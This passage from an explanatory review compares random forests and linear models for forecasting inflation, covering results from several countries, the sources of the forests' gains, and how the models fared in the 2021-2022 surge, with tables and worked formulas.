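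Goods inflation is the exception, where tree models did well. Over the full period, only a random forest and a boosted-tree model significantly beat the official forecast at any horizon. Before the pandemic, three ridge regressions matched or beat the official forecast at every horizon. But it was a weak benchmark for goods in those years, since a random walk with drift was as accurate at nearly every horizon and more accurate at five months. The whole comparison is also small, with four forecasts a year and at most 56 per horizon.

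The euro-area forest did better against official forecasts. Lenza and colleagues found that its median forecast was similarly accurate to the published projections of the Eurosystem, which consists of the European Central Bank and the euro countries' national central banks. Eurosystem staff also know about coming tax changes, but this may have given them less of an advantage because a Dutch tax change can move Dutch inflation a lot but has only a small effect on the euro-area average.

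The ECB also surveys professional forecasters every quarter. For headline inflation a year ahead, the survey was more accurate, with a CRPS of 0.87 against the forest's 0.93, in line with Faust and Wright's finding that surveys are hard to beat. For average inflation over the current calendar year, the forest was more accurate, and its lead grew as the year went on.

| Forecast made in | Forest | Survey |
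|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Second quarter | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Third quarter | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Fourth quarter | 0.08 | 0.21 |

By the fourth quarter, most of the year's inflation is already public, and the forecasts differ mainly in how much uncertainty remains about the rest. The forest's range of outcomes was narrower than the survey's. A simple linear model might have had the same advantage, but the comparison doesn't include one. The forest also used revised data, while the forecasters in the survey had only the figures published at the time.

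Lenza and colleagues built a similar random forest from French data and compared its forecasts with those of Insee, the national statistical office. The forest's estimates for the current month were less accurate than Insee's, which draw on early price data and staff judgement, and it reacted more slowly to sharp movements in inflation.

### The main comparisons side by side

The percentages compare the forest's error with that of the linear rival, so a minus sign favours the forest.

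| Country and test period | Linear rival | Forest's error | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1990–2000 | Ridge | −3% on average | Forest alone in the confidence set only at 12 months |
| United States, 2001–2015 | Ridge | −2% on average | At least eight other models stay in the set at every horizon |
| United States, 1986–2025 | ARIMA | +63% at 1 month, −28% at 12 | No test; possible leakage |
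| United States, from 2007, revised data | OLS, same nine predictors | Under −1% at 3 months, −8% at 6, +1% at 12 | No test; possible leakage |
| Netherlands, 2010–2023 | Path-average ridge | Higher overall | Confidence-set p-values favour ridge, except for goods |
| Euro area, 2002–2022, headline | Average of 500 vector autoregressions | +2% to +10% (CRPS) | Differences relatively small |
| Euro area, 2002–2022, core | Average of 500 vector autoregressions | 0% to −5% (CRPS) | Differences relatively small |
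| Switzerland, 2000–2025 | ARIMA | +45% at 1 month, −31% at 12 | No test; possible leakage |

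## When a forest wins, is it because inflation is non-linear?

Non-linearity is only part of the reason. In the American data, linear regressions achieve about three quarters of the forest's improvement over an AR model when they use variables that trees have selected. Some of the remaining quarter probably comes from non-linearity. But a forest could beat OLS even if inflation were perfectly linear, so a win over OLS doesn't show that the economy has thresholds or interactions.

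In their 2017 conference slides, Medeiros and colleagues took the forest's first place as a sign that inflation is non-linear, although ridge was only 2% or 3% behind. But a forest differs from OLS in several ways, so non-linearity may not be the reason it won.

| Possible reason for the lower error | Comparison that would isolate it |
|---|---|
| More predictors | Give a linear model the same predictors |
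| A better choice of predictors | Fit a linear model to the predictors the trees chose |
| Averaging many models | Average many linear regressions, each fitted to a resample |
| Shrinking noisy estimates | Use a penalised regression, or run both models on artificial data from a linear equation |
| An easier target | Construct the target in the same way for both models |
| Non-linearity | Add squares, products or kinks to the linear model and change nothing else |

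### A forest can win in a linear economy

Suppose inflation is a linear function of 30 uncorrelated predictors, plus noise with a variance of 1. Let S be the variance of the predictable part. OLS estimates the 30 slopes from T independent months, and mistakes in those estimates add roughly 30/T to its expected squared error. Now multiply every estimated slope by a number c between 0 and 1. The expected squared error becomes

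$$1+(1-c)^2S+c^2\,\frac{30}{T}$$

The middle term is the bias from making the slopes too small, and the last term is the estimation noise that remains. The best choice is c = S/(S + 30/T).

With 216 months of data and predictors that could explain 10% of the variation in inflation, the best c is 0.44, and the shrunken forecast has an RMSE 3.4% below that of OLS. If the predictors could explain half the variation, the best c is 0.88 and the gain is 0.7%. Shrinking therefore helps most when the predictors explain little. A gain of 3% is as large as many of the leads in this literature.

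A forest shrinks its estimates without an explicit penalty. Suppose inflation depends on only one of three predictors, the output gap, and each tree makes a single split on one predictor drawn at random. A third of the trees split on the gap and predict one point of extra inflation in a boom. The others split on irrelevant predictors and predict roughly the average. The forest therefore predicts a third of a point of extra inflation. Deeper trees have more chances to split on the gap, so they shrink its effect less.

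Mentch and Zhou (2020), in *Randomization as Regularization*, argue that this is a large part of why forests work. They measure a model's flexibility by its degrees of freedom,

$$df=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_i \mathrm{Cov}(\hat y_i,y_i)$$

which is how closely the fitted values follow the outcomes, noise included. For OLS this equals the number of coefficients. It falls in ridge regression as the penalty rises, and it falls in a forest as each split considers fewer predictors. In their simulations, restricting the splits helped most when the signal was weak and could do harm when it was strong.

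Mentch and Zhou also tried the same technique without trees, using forward selection, which builds a linear regression by adding, one at a time, the predictor that most reduces the error. They ran it on many resamples, let it choose from only a random subset of predictors at each step, and averaged the results. This method has no splits or thresholds, and it also did surprisingly well when the signal was weak.

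Monthly inflation a year ahead looks like a weak-signal problem, since the American forest did about as well as always predicting the correct average. The account also fits the failure of Grob and colleagues' forest, which was much less accurate than an ARIMA model at predicting next month's year-on-year rate. That rate is easy to predict from this month's.

Shrinkage doesn't explain every win, though. Kohlscheen's pooled regression barely overfits, so shrinkage has almost no estimation noise to remove. His forest's 8% lead must come mostly from something else, such as curvature, differences between countries, or leakage.

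### Swapping one part of the forest at a time

In their 2019 working paper, Medeiros and colleagues added two hybrid models to separate the choice of variables from non-linearity.

One hybrid uses trees to choose the variables but linear regression to make the forecasts. For each resample, the researchers grew a single tree with 20 nodes and ran an OLS regression on the variables it split on. They then averaged the forecasts from all the resamples. If this hybrid matched the forest, the choice of variables would be enough to explain the forest's success.

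The other hybrid uses the adaptive lasso, a linear method, to choose the variables and then grows a full forest on them. If this hybrid forecast as accurately as the ordinary forest, it would matter little whether the trees chose the variables.

The table gives RMSEs for 1990–2015, divided by the random walk's RMSE. The average column is calculated from the published ratios for single months 1 to 12 months ahead. The last column is for total inflation over the next 12 months.

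| Model | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | Average | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| OLS on the trees' variables | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Forest on the lasso's variables | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Ridge | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Adaptive lasso | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
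| Bagged linear regressions | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| AR model | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 1.22 |

In forecasts of single months, the forest's error is on average 2% below that of each hybrid. Growing a forest on the variables the adaptive lasso selects lowers the error by 3% compared with the lasso's own linear forecast. Medeiros and colleagues conclude that non-linearity and variable selection both matter. The results support this, but the effects are small, and one month ahead the linear hybrid is more accurate than the forest.

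The differences are also hard to distinguish from chance. The researchers used a 50% model confidence set, which discards models much more readily than the usual 90% set. The linear hybrid stayed in the set at 14 of the 15 horizons, and the forest hybrid at all 15.

Neither hybrid cleanly isolates the effect of non-linearity. The linear hybrid fits up to 20 coefficients by OLS in each resample, with no penalty, so some of its shortfall may be estimation noise. The other hybrid uses only variables that a linear method chose, and that method can drop a variable that matters only in combination with another. Its shortfall could therefore come from missing interactions, which would be evidence for non-linearity rather than for variable selection.

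Averaging doesn't seem to be the main reason for the forest's lead. Bagged linear regression also averages forecasts, after selecting predictors and fitting OLS on each of 100 resamples, but for single months it was less accurate than one ridge regression. For the euro area, Lenza and colleagues compared the forest with an average of 500 linear models and found that the forest had no consistent lead.

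### Why is the gap so much larger for a whole year?

For total inflation over the next 12 months, the forest's error is 13% below ridge's and 18% below the linear hybrid's. When Medeiros and colleagues repeated the test for 2001–2015 with the data available at each date, the ratios were 0.65 for the forest and 0.96 for ridge. These are the largest gaps between a forest and a well-equipped linear model in the US results.

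A model's small advantage in monthly forecasts can become much larger when the forecasts are added up over a year. Suppose each monthly error is the sum of independent noise with a variance of 1 and a persistent error that is the same in all 12 months, with a mean square of 0.08 for ridge and 0.04 for the forest. For a single month, the mean squared errors are 1.08 and 1.04, so the forest's RMSE is 2% lower. Over the year, the noise variance adds up to 12, while the persistent error is multiplied by 12 and its mean square by 144. The annual mean squared errors are therefore 23.5 and 17.8, and the forest's RMSE is 13% lower.

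Both differences are close to the actual ones, so the annual result may reflect the same advantage as the monthly result. The annual result suggests that the forest makes smaller persistent errors, which matters to a central bank concerned with inflation over a year. But persistent errors can come from either fitting a straight line to a curve or noisy coefficients on slow-moving predictors. Bagged linear regressions had a ratio of 0.82 for the whole year, so a linear method can come within about 6% of the forest. The 12-month totals also overlap heavily, and the test period includes only a few large swings in inflation.

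### Varying four features separately

Goulet Coulombe, Leroux and colleagues (2020), in *How is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?*, ran a broader experiment, forecasting five US series, including consumer prices, at horizons of 1 to 24 months, with a test period from 1980 to 2017. They built models that differ in one feature at a time to estimate what each feature adds, rather than to find the best model.

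For every forecast, they calculated an out-of-sample $R^2$, which is one minus the squared error divided by the variance of the series. For each feature f, they then estimated

$$R^2_{t,h,v,m}=\alpha_f+\phi_{t,v,h}+u_{t,h,v,m}$$

across models m that differ only in that feature. The term $\phi_{t,v,h}$ absorbs how hard series v was to forecast at date t and horizon h, so $\alpha_f$ is the average gain from adding the feature.

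| Feature | All five series | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Non-linearity | Raises $R^2$ in almost all cases, by up to 23 percentage points | Positive and significant in most cases |
| Lasso, ridge or elastic net instead of a few common factors | No gain on average; sparse models lose up to 20 points | Among the least harmful |
| Cross-validation instead of a standard information criterion (BIC) | −0.04 points with K-fold, −1.35 with later data | With past inflation alone, K-fold loses its usual edge over later data |
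| A loss function that ignores small errors | Usually harmful | One of the few exceptions among non-linear models |
| Over 100 extra series | Gain tends to grow with the horizon | Gain grows sharply with the horizon |

Common factors, which condense many series into a few, did well across the five series. For inflation, however, Medeiros and colleagues found that factor models were clearly less accurate than ridge regression.

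Non-linearity is the largest effect, and Goulet Coulombe and colleagues call it "the true game changer". Their case rests on using two very different non-linear methods. Besides forests, they used kernel ridge regression, which applies a ridge penalty to a huge set of curved transformations of the predictors without having to list them. It measures how similar two months are with

$$K(x,x')=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

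and forecasts with a weighted sum of these similarities. Comparing kernel ridge with ordinary ridge is a fairly clean test, because both have the same kind of penalty. Comparing a forest with OLS is less clean, because the forest also brings averaging and random subsets. When the forest and kernel ridge give similar gains, the likely cause is the non-linearity they share.

In models with many predictors, the forest and kernel ridge had similar gains for four of the five series. The exception was inflation, where the forest did better than kernel ridge with many predictors but worse with past inflation alone. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues infer that the type of non-linearity matters for inflation. Some of the forest's gain may also come from features of the method other than its non-linearity.

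Kernel ridge regression using only past inflation was the most accurate model at 3, 9 and 12 months. This is better evidence of non-linearity than the forest's wins, because neither extra predictors nor averaging trees can explain it. However, the test starts in 1980, when inflation was about to fall from double digits, so a curve linking past to future inflation may partly capture the change in monetary policy at that time. In a plot of the 12-month errors over time, non-linear models and extra data clearly improved the forecasts of every series except inflation.

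In other work, non-linearity plays a smaller role. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning*, forecast the full range of possible economic outcomes from a large set of predictors. They found that shrinkage was essential and that non-linearity brought only limited improvements. Their result isn't specific to inflation, but it is consistent with the small gaps in accuracy between forests and ridge regression.

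### How the target changes the ranking

A path-average forecast predicts each month's price change separately and adds the changes up. Let $Y_t$ be the seasonally adjusted price index and $\hat y_{t+i}$ the predicted log change in month t + i. The predicted index is

$$\hat Y_{t+h}=\exp\Big(\ln Y_t+\sum_{i=1}^{h}\hat y_{t+i}\Big)$$

The forecaster puts the seasonal pattern back and compares the result with the index 12 months earlier. For example, ignoring seasonality, if the index is 120 and the model predicts rises of 0.2% in each of the next three months, the predicted index is 120.7. If the index was 118 nine months ago, predicted year-on-year inflation is 2.3%.

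In the Dutch study, ridge ranked worst with direct forecasts but best with path averaging, which is a strong reason not to infer non-linearity from a ranking. If each monthly change is a linear function of today's predictors, $a_i+b_ix_t$, then the sum of 12 changes is also linear, with a slope equal to the sum of the $b_i$. Adding up the months therefore doesn't change whether the economy is linear. Yet an economist could have concluded that forecasting Dutch inflation required trees after seeing only the direct forecasts, or that it didn't after seeing only the path averages.

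Berben and colleagues also measured the predictors differently in the two versions, using annual changes for the direct forecasts and monthly changes for the path averages. This may explain some of the reversal.

For headline inflation, no direct forecast was significantly better than its path-average counterpart at any horizon. For core and services inflation the results were mixed, and models based on common factors sometimes did better with direct forecasts. Berben and colleagues suggest, following earlier work, that monthly targets are easier to forecast because each may depend on only a few predictors. If each of 12 months depended on three different predictors, the annual total would depend on 36. Having fewer relevant predictors would help a lasso or a forest, which can concentrate on a few. The explanation is less convincing for ridge, which keeps all the predictors.

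A forest can also beat ridge when forecasts are made by path averaging. The whole-year forecasts in the American study are also sums of monthly forecasts, and the forest was clearly more accurate there.

### Screening the predictors first

A forest can choose predictors poorly when most of those available are useless. *Targeting Predictors in Random Forest Regression* (Borup et al., 2023) recommends removing weak predictors before growing the forest. This makes individual trees more accurate but also more alike, so removing too many predictors can make the forest's forecasts worse.

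How much screening helps depends on how many predictors each split considers. Suppose 5 of the 532 Dutch predictors are useful. If each split considers a third of the 532, or 177, there is an 87% chance that they include at least one useful predictor. If it considers the square root, or 23, the chance is only 20%. Screening down to 30 predictors raises the chance under the square-root rule to 63%, provided all five useful ones are kept.

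This may help explain why the Dutch forest did worse than the American one. Medeiros and colleagues considered a third of the predictors at each split, while Berben and colleagues used the default settings of a program called ranger, which considers the square root of their number. The evidence on screening supports this explanation only weakly. Screening brought modest gains in the Dutch data, and in the American data, growing the forest on the variables the adaptive lasso selected made it slightly worse.

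Beck and Wolf (2025), in *Forecasting Inflation With the Hedged Random Forest*, use the unequal tree weights of Beck and colleagues to forecast inflation. Any improvement comes from how the forecasts are combined, because the trees are the same.

Since settings like these affect accuracy, a forest's loss is as hard to interpret as a win. Ridge regression beat a forest in the Netherlands, but that doesn't show that Dutch inflation is linear, because the forest may have had too few useful predictors at each split or too few years of data to find the thresholds.

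### Do the gains come when theory predicts them?

Medeiros and colleagues also cite the timing of the forest's gains as evidence of non-linearity. They compared squared errors across states of the economy and found that the forest's advantage was larger in recessions and when uncertainty was high. Economic theory gives reasons to expect non-linear behaviour in such periods. For example, firms that find it expensive to dismiss workers may stop responding to small changes in demand when the outlook is very uncertain, and a central bank can't cut interest rates much below zero.

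However, squared errors exaggerate differences between models in turbulent periods. If both models' errors double, the gap between their squared errors quadruples, even though their relative accuracy is unchanged. The forest's advantage in recessions was also not statistically significant, and only 34 of the 312 months were in recessions. In the 2017 results, which compare RMSEs as ratios, its lead over ridge was smaller in recessions than in expansions.

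Goulet Coulombe and colleagues found that non-linear models gained more when uncertainty was high and credit was tight. Their $R^2$ divides every squared error by the same variance in calm and turbulent months, so it has the same problem. Their estimates also combine all five series, so they may be weak evidence about inflation.

### Adding curves to the linear model

The most direct test is to add squares and products of the predictors to a linear method and change nothing else. Medeiros and colleagues ran such models as a robustness check on the forest. Comparing them with the same models without these terms shows what the terms add.

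| Model | 1 month | 6 months | 12 months | Average | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive lasso | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| Adaptive lasso with squares and products | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Lasso | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Lasso with squares and products | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 1.04 |

With the adaptive lasso, the extra terms lower the average monthly error by 3% and the whole-year error by 17%, which brings the whole-year error close to the forest's 0.77. With the plain lasso, the same terms raise the average monthly error by 1% and the whole-year error by 6%. The terms make both methods' one-month-ahead forecasts worse.

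American inflation therefore seems to contain some non-linearity that a forecaster can use, mainly at horizons beyond a month or two. But the gain is small enough that changing the regression's penalty can eliminate it. Beating OLS shows only that the OLS equation could be improved, so an economist who wants to use a forest's accuracy as evidence that the economy is non-linear should compare the forest with a penalised regression that has the same predictors and target, and then with the same regression with non-linear terms added.

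## How did forests and linear models cope with the 2021-2022 inflation surge?

Neither random forests nor linear models predicted the surge. *Who Saw It Coming?* (Stevanović, 2026) used data up to December 2020 to forecast US inflation for 2021. The forecasts averaged 3.5% from a simple linear model and 3.0% across five machine-learning models, including a random forest. Actual inflation averaged 6.9%. Once the surge had begun, the models adapted at different speeds, and some that had done well in calmer years fell behind.

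Unlike a linear model, a random forest can't forecast inflation above the highest rate in its training data. This limit doesn't explain why forests missed the 2021-2022 surge, because the US training data included the higher inflation of the 1970s.

### Why a forest can't forecast record inflation

A forest's forecast is a weighted average of past outcomes, so it can't exceed the highest of them. Averaging over trees keeps it well below even that. Suppose, generously, that every leaf holds one month and every tree picks the highest outcome in its resample. About 63% of resamples contain the record month, 23% miss it but contain the second-highest month, and 9% miss both but contain the third. The most that a large forest can forecast is therefore

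$$0.632\,y_{(1)}+0.233\,y_{(2)}+0.086\,y_{(3)}+\dots$$

where $y_{(1)}$ is the highest past rate, $y_{(2)}$ the next highest, and so on. If inflation reached 10% in one month and never exceeded 5% in any other, the limit is 8.2%. If every leaf instead averages at least five different months with equal weight, the limit drops to 6%. Actual forecasts are lower still, because many trees group the current month with ordinary ones.

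Unlike a tree, a linear regression extends its slope beyond the range of its data. After a record rise in the oil price, the regression does better than a tree if firms pass on large cost increases in the same proportion as small ones, but it forecasts too much inflation if they pass on much less.

However, a linear model needs an extreme predictor value to make an extreme forecast. In an AR(1) with a slope between zero and one, the forecast always lies between the latest inflation rate and the long-run average. When both are low, as they were at the end of 2020, an AR(1) can't forecast a surge either.

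### Raising the limit

A forecaster can raise the highest inflation rate a forest can forecast by having it forecast the change in inflation and adding that to the latest rate. The limit is then the latest rate plus the largest past rise. If inflation is 5% and its largest 12-month rise in the data was 4 points, the forest can forecast up to 9%, even if inflation has never been above 5%. At a starting rate of 1.5%, the limit is only 5.5%, so this approach helps more once a surge is under way than before it starts. It has a drawback at the peak, when the forecast starts from a very high rate and the trees must predict the fall.

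Path-average forecasts also raise the limit, because they combine a separate forecast for each month. If prices never rose by more than 1% in a month in the training data, a forest could still forecast year-on-year inflation of up to 12.7%, which may be far above any annual rate in that data. To get close to 12.7%, though, it would have to predict a near-record rise every month.

The simplest remedy is a longer sample that includes the 1970s, although this also brings in decades when monetary policy was different.

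### What the models forecast for 2021

For each month of 2021, Stevanović forecast annualised monthly inflation, which is 1,200 times the monthly change in the log of the CPI. The linear benchmark was an ARMA(1,1), which predicts inflation from its latest value and the latest forecast error.

The machine-learning models were ridge, the lasso, the elastic net, a 500-tree random forest and a neural network. All five used lags of about 128 US series, eight common factors and past inflation. The published tables give only the average of the five forecasts.

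Stevanović also tried two models that let the relationship change over time. One switches between low-inflation and high-inflation regimes, and the other lets its coefficients drift from the start of 2020. Four corrected versions of the ARMA model use information from the 1970s. The RMSEs in the table are calculated from the published monthly forecasts.

| Model | Average forecast for 2021 (%) | RMSE over the 12 months |
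|---|---|---|
| ARMA, data from 1960 | 3.52 | 4.3 |
| Regime-switching autoregression | 3.29 | 4.6 |
| Average of five machine-learning models | 3.00 | 4.9 |
| Autoregression with drifting coefficients | 1.73 | 6.0 |
| ARMA plus its 1978 forecast errors | 6.83 | 3.3 |
| ARMA plus its average errors in 1973–1980 | 5.00 | 3.2 |
| ARMA fitted only to 1973–1980 | 6.19 | 2.4 |
| ARMA weighted towards months with similar oil-price growth | 7.82 | 2.4 |
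| Actual inflation | 6.93 | |

Inflation in 2021 stayed within the range a forest could forecast. The highest monthly rate that year was 11.5%, and the training data included higher rates, such as 14.1% in December 1979. A forest could have forecast 6.9% by giving about 45% of its weight to months like those of 1979, when inflation averaged 12.45%, and the rest to months with inflation of 2.5%. It probably gave the high-inflation months too little weight.

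Human forecasters missed the surge too. The Blue Chip consensus of private forecasters predicted inflation of 2.0% in January 2021 and still only 3.3% by June. Furman (2022) blamed a failure to take economic models seriously enough. Purely statistical models would have helped only a little, since even the ARMA model forecast just 3.5%, about half the actual rate.

### Was the sample to blame?

Stevanović argues that the main problem was the mix of periods in the data, rather than the form of the models. Inflation was mostly low and stable between the mid-1980s and 2020, so a model fitted to the whole sample mainly reflects how inflation behaves in calm times.

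The ARMA model's long-run forecast depends on the period used to fit it. This forecast equals the model's intercept divided by one minus its slope on past inflation. With data starting in 1960, the intercept is 0.49 and the slope is 0.86, so forecasts settle at 3.5%. With data from 1973–1980 only, the intercept is 0.83 and the slope is 0.90, so they settle at 8.3%.

The forecasts partly support the argument. On the full sample, very different models gave average forecasts between 1.7% and 3.5%. Changing the sample while keeping the ARMA form raised the forecast from 3.5% to 6.2%. But Stevanović did not fit a forest or a ridge regression to the 1970s alone, so the comparison doesn't show whether model form would have mattered with better-chosen data.

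It also doesn't show whether the forest did worse than ridge. The forest could have forecast 5%, with the other four models averaging 2.5%.

It is also hard to separate the effect of a forest's sample from the effect of its form, because fitting the forest determines how much weight each past month gets. The last correction in the table similarly gives more weight to months when oil prices were growing about as fast as in December 2020. But it measures similarity by one variable that an economist picked, while the forest uses hundreds, most of which probably looked nothing like they did in the 1970s. The models that Goulet Coulombe, Göbel and Klieber studied did draw on the 1970s when forecasting the 2022 peak, but by then high inflation was itself among the predictors.

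Household surveys show a similar pattern in people's forecasts. In February 2021, Americans over 60, who had lived through the 1970s, expected inflation of 4.0% over the next year, while those under 40 expected 3.0%. The older group's forecast was closer to actual inflation. But the older group had also expected about half a percentage point more inflation than the younger group before 2020, when inflation was low. Remembering the 1970s may raise people's forecasts whether inflation is high or low.

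### Hindsight in the 1970s correction

The correction that gave 6.83% has three steps:

1. Fit the ARMA model to data up to January 1978 and forecast the next 12 months.
2. Subtract each forecast from actual inflation to get 12 errors.
3. Add these errors, month by month, to the ordinary forecasts for 2021.

The corrected forecast's annual average is only 0.1 points from the actual average, but this is partly luck, because large monthly errors largely cancelled out. For example, the forecast was 4.9 points too high in August and 6.9 points too low in October. Of the four corrections, this one gives the most accurate annual average but the least accurate monthly forecasts.

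A bigger problem is that Stevanović chose 1978 because inflation then resembled inflation in early 2021, which a forecaster in December 2020 had not yet seen. Starting points between September 1977 and April 1979 give forecasts of 6% to 8%, but starting points in 1974 and 1975 give negative forecasts because inflation fell after the first oil shock. Averaging the errors over all 96 starting points from 1973 to 1980 gives 5.0%, which is a fairer measure of what the 1970s alone could contribute.

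When the model is refitted to the 1970s, its forecasts are less sensitive to the exact dates. Stevanović tried 56 windows, and 34 of them gave forecasts between 5.5% and 8.5%. The estimates are still fragile, since one software package gave 6.19% and another gave 7.69% for the same window, 1973–1980.

Stevanović replies that a forecaster could have spotted the resemblance to the 1970s in December 2020, from rising oil prices, strained supply chains and very loose monetary and fiscal policy. One of the signals he cites is the New York Fed's index of supply-chain pressure, which the bank first published in January 2022, although shipping delays were visible earlier. He also reports using the 1970s as his reference in May 2021, when his forecasts were far above any others available. He therefore didn't choose the decade after seeing the whole year, but inflation had already been rising for several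 months by then.

He ran one test on a different episode, forecasting 1979 inflation from December 1978. The ordinary ARMA model forecast 8.0%, against the actual 12.45%. Adding the errors from 1973 gave 12.9%, and refitting the model to 1973–1975 gave 9.1%. Weighting by oil-price growth gave only 7.7%, because oil prices were not yet rising quickly.

Both tests use only years that had a surge. A convincing test would also include years when oil prices rose quickly but inflation stayed low, because the correction would have wrongly predicted a surge in those years. Suppose inflation will be either 6.93%, as in 2021, or 3.52%, as the ARMA model forecast. Adding 3.31 points nearly removes the error in the first case but creates a 3.31-point error in the second. The correction lowers the expected squared error only if the chance of a surge is at least about 50%. A forecaster who put the chance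 at 20% would minimize that error by adding about 0.7 points, for a forecast of 4.2%.

This weakens the figure of 6.83% more than it weakens the broader argument. Data from a period of stable inflation do lead to forecasts of stable inflation, whatever the model. But a forecaster still has to know when to rely on data from the 1970s, and these tests don't show that anyone could have known to do so in December 2020.

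### Catching up during 2021

Models can also adapt after a surge begins. Stevanović refitted them each month from January to September 2021, using the data available at the time, and forecast the rest of the year. The ARMA forecasts rose gradually but never went much above 5%. The machine-learning forecasts stayed near 3% until May. After that, they were higher for the next few months but still showed inflation returning quickly to its pre-pandemic level.

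An AR model adapts through its predictors, without refitting. With a slope of 0.8, a 1-point rise in inflation raises the next forecast by 0.8 points. A forest responds only if the rise moves the current month into different leaves. The forecast can jump if the leaves for high inflation contain months from the 1970s, but in a sample that starts in 2003, those leaves contain months when inflation was only slightly above average.

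Both methods get new training examples with a delay. For a 12-month direct forecast made in June 2021, the newest example paired the pandemic conditions of June 2020 with high inflation a year later, and that pairing was of little use for forecasting 2022.

### US rankings after 2020

Newer quarterly results support Naghi and co-authors' finding that the random forest did worse on US inflation from 2020 onward. *LGB+* (Goulet Coulombe, 2026) compares forecasts of US CPI inflation over two periods, 2007–2019 and 2021 to early 2025. The table shows each model's RMSE divided by that of an AR model with four lags.

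| Model | 1 quarter, before | 1 quarter, after | 2 quarters, before | 2 quarters, after | 4 quarters, before | 4 quarters, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.96 | 1.18 | 0.83 | 1.16 | 0.90 | 1.22 |
| Boosted trees | 1.06 | 1.58 | 1.01 | 1.16 | 0.87 | 1.25 |
| Kernel ridge | 1.03 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Professional forecasters | 0.86 | 1.59 | 0.76 | 1.29 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

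Before the surge, the forest beat a short autoregression (AR) at every horizon, but its errors then became 16% to 22% larger than the AR model's at every horizon. Ordinary ridge regression, which is also linear, got worse by more. One quarter ahead, its error rose from 1.05 to 1.44 times the AR model's, so the forest's lead over ridge grew from 9% to 18%.

Kernel ridge, which is non-linear but has no trees, was the most accurate of the four at every horizon after 2020, so non-linearity doesn't seem to have been the problem either. Part of the trees' trouble may have been the lack of linear terms. When Goulet Coulombe included simple linear terms in the training of boosted trees, the post-2020 ratio at one quarter ahead fell from 1.58 to 1.03 in one version and 1.14 in another. At four quarters ahead, it fell only from 1.25 to 1.18 and 1.20.

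These rankings are based on 17 quarters, and the forest's forecasts one quarter ahead aren't significantly less accurate than the AR model's in statistical tests. Goulet Coulombe refitted the models only every two years, which left little chance to update them with data from the surge as it happened. The period also includes both the rise in inflation and the fall, so a model could rank well by forecasting only the fall accurately.

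In India and the Netherlands, by contrast, tree-based models did relatively better when the test included the pandemic.

### Boosted trees and British shop prices

*Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) separates the rise in inflation from the fall more clearly. It uses the individual prices behind the UK's CPI, about 90,000 a month from 1996 to 2024. Products enter and leave the data too often for their individual prices to serve as predictors, so the study summarises the prices in each of 11 spending categories. It calculates the share of prices that didn't change, the average size of the changes, and nine points in the distribution of those changes. Using 12 monthly values of each measure gives 1,452 predictors.

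They fitted boosted trees to these predictors on rolling ten-year windows and forecast monthly inflation up to 24 months ahead. The benchmark was a seasonal ARIMA model, a linear model that predicts inflation from its past values and allows for the time of year. The trees had a larger mean absolute error than the benchmark at all 24 horizons in 2015–2019, but a smaller one at 23 of the 24 in 2020–2024, by up to about 40% at the longest horizons.

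At the 12-month horizon, neither the trees nor the ARIMA model predicted the rise in inflation in 2021–2022. The trees' advantage came from 2023 and 2024, when they forecast a gradual decline while the ARIMA model forecast that inflation would stay high. One possible reason is that the ten-year training window by then included the surge, so the trees had recent examples of high inflation and what followed.

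Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave the same kind of trees 36 ordinary economic series instead of detailed prices. The trees were less accurate than the ARIMA model at every horizon before 2020 but more accurate at 19 of 24 afterwards, by 10.5% on average across all horizons. However, the researchers did not give the price data to a ridge regression, so the study can't show how much of the gain came from the trees and how much from the extra data.

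The statistical evidence for the detailed prices is mixed. A test over the full 2007–2024 period found no significant advantage over the ARIMA model (p = 0.152). A second test searched all stretches of 6 to 12 months at all 24 horizons and found a period in which the trees did better, after adjusting for the size of the search (p = 0.041).

Since the best model changed over time, Chen and colleagues combined all three forecasts with weights that depend on recent errors. For each horizon, the weight on model k is updated by

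$$v_t^k\propto\left[(1-\alpha)\,v_{t-1}^k+\frac{\alpha}{3}\right]e^{-\eta\,\ell_t^k}$$

where $\ell_t^k$ is the model's latest absolute error, η is 0.5 and α is 0.02. If one model's error is 0.2 points larger than another's, its weight falls by about 10% relative to the other's that month. The α term returns a little weight to every model, so that one with a poor record can recover.

The combination was about as accurate as the ARIMA model before 2020 and more accurate at every horizon afterwards, by 16% on average. Adding the detailed prices to a combination of the other two forecasts made no difference on average before 2020 and cut the error by a statistically significant 2.9% afterwards. A single boosted-tree model with all the predictors did worse than the combination, by about 20% before 2020 and 4% afterwards.

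The weights also adjust late, because the error of a 12-month forecast can't be measured until a year later. The weight on the detailed-price forecast at that horizon therefore peaked only in 2023, when UK inflation was already falling.

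## What can an economist learn from each model about why inflation moves?

A linear regression gives the direction and size of each predictor's link with inflation, along with a standard error. A random forest can reveal thresholds that the regression omits, but only through further calculations, most of which give no measure of uncertainty. Neither model shows by itself what causes inflation. Kohlscheen fitted both to the same six predictors, and in places the two sets of results suggest opposite conclusions.

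### What a regression reports

A regression coefficient is the change in predicted inflation when one predictor rises by one unit and the others stay the same. In Kohlscheen's pooled regression, the coefficient on expected inflation is 1.989 with a standard error of about 0.047, which gives a 95% confidence interval from 1.90 to 2.08.

The forecast also splits exactly into contributions from the predictors:

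$$\hat y-\bar y=\sum_k b_k\,(x_k-\bar x_k)$$

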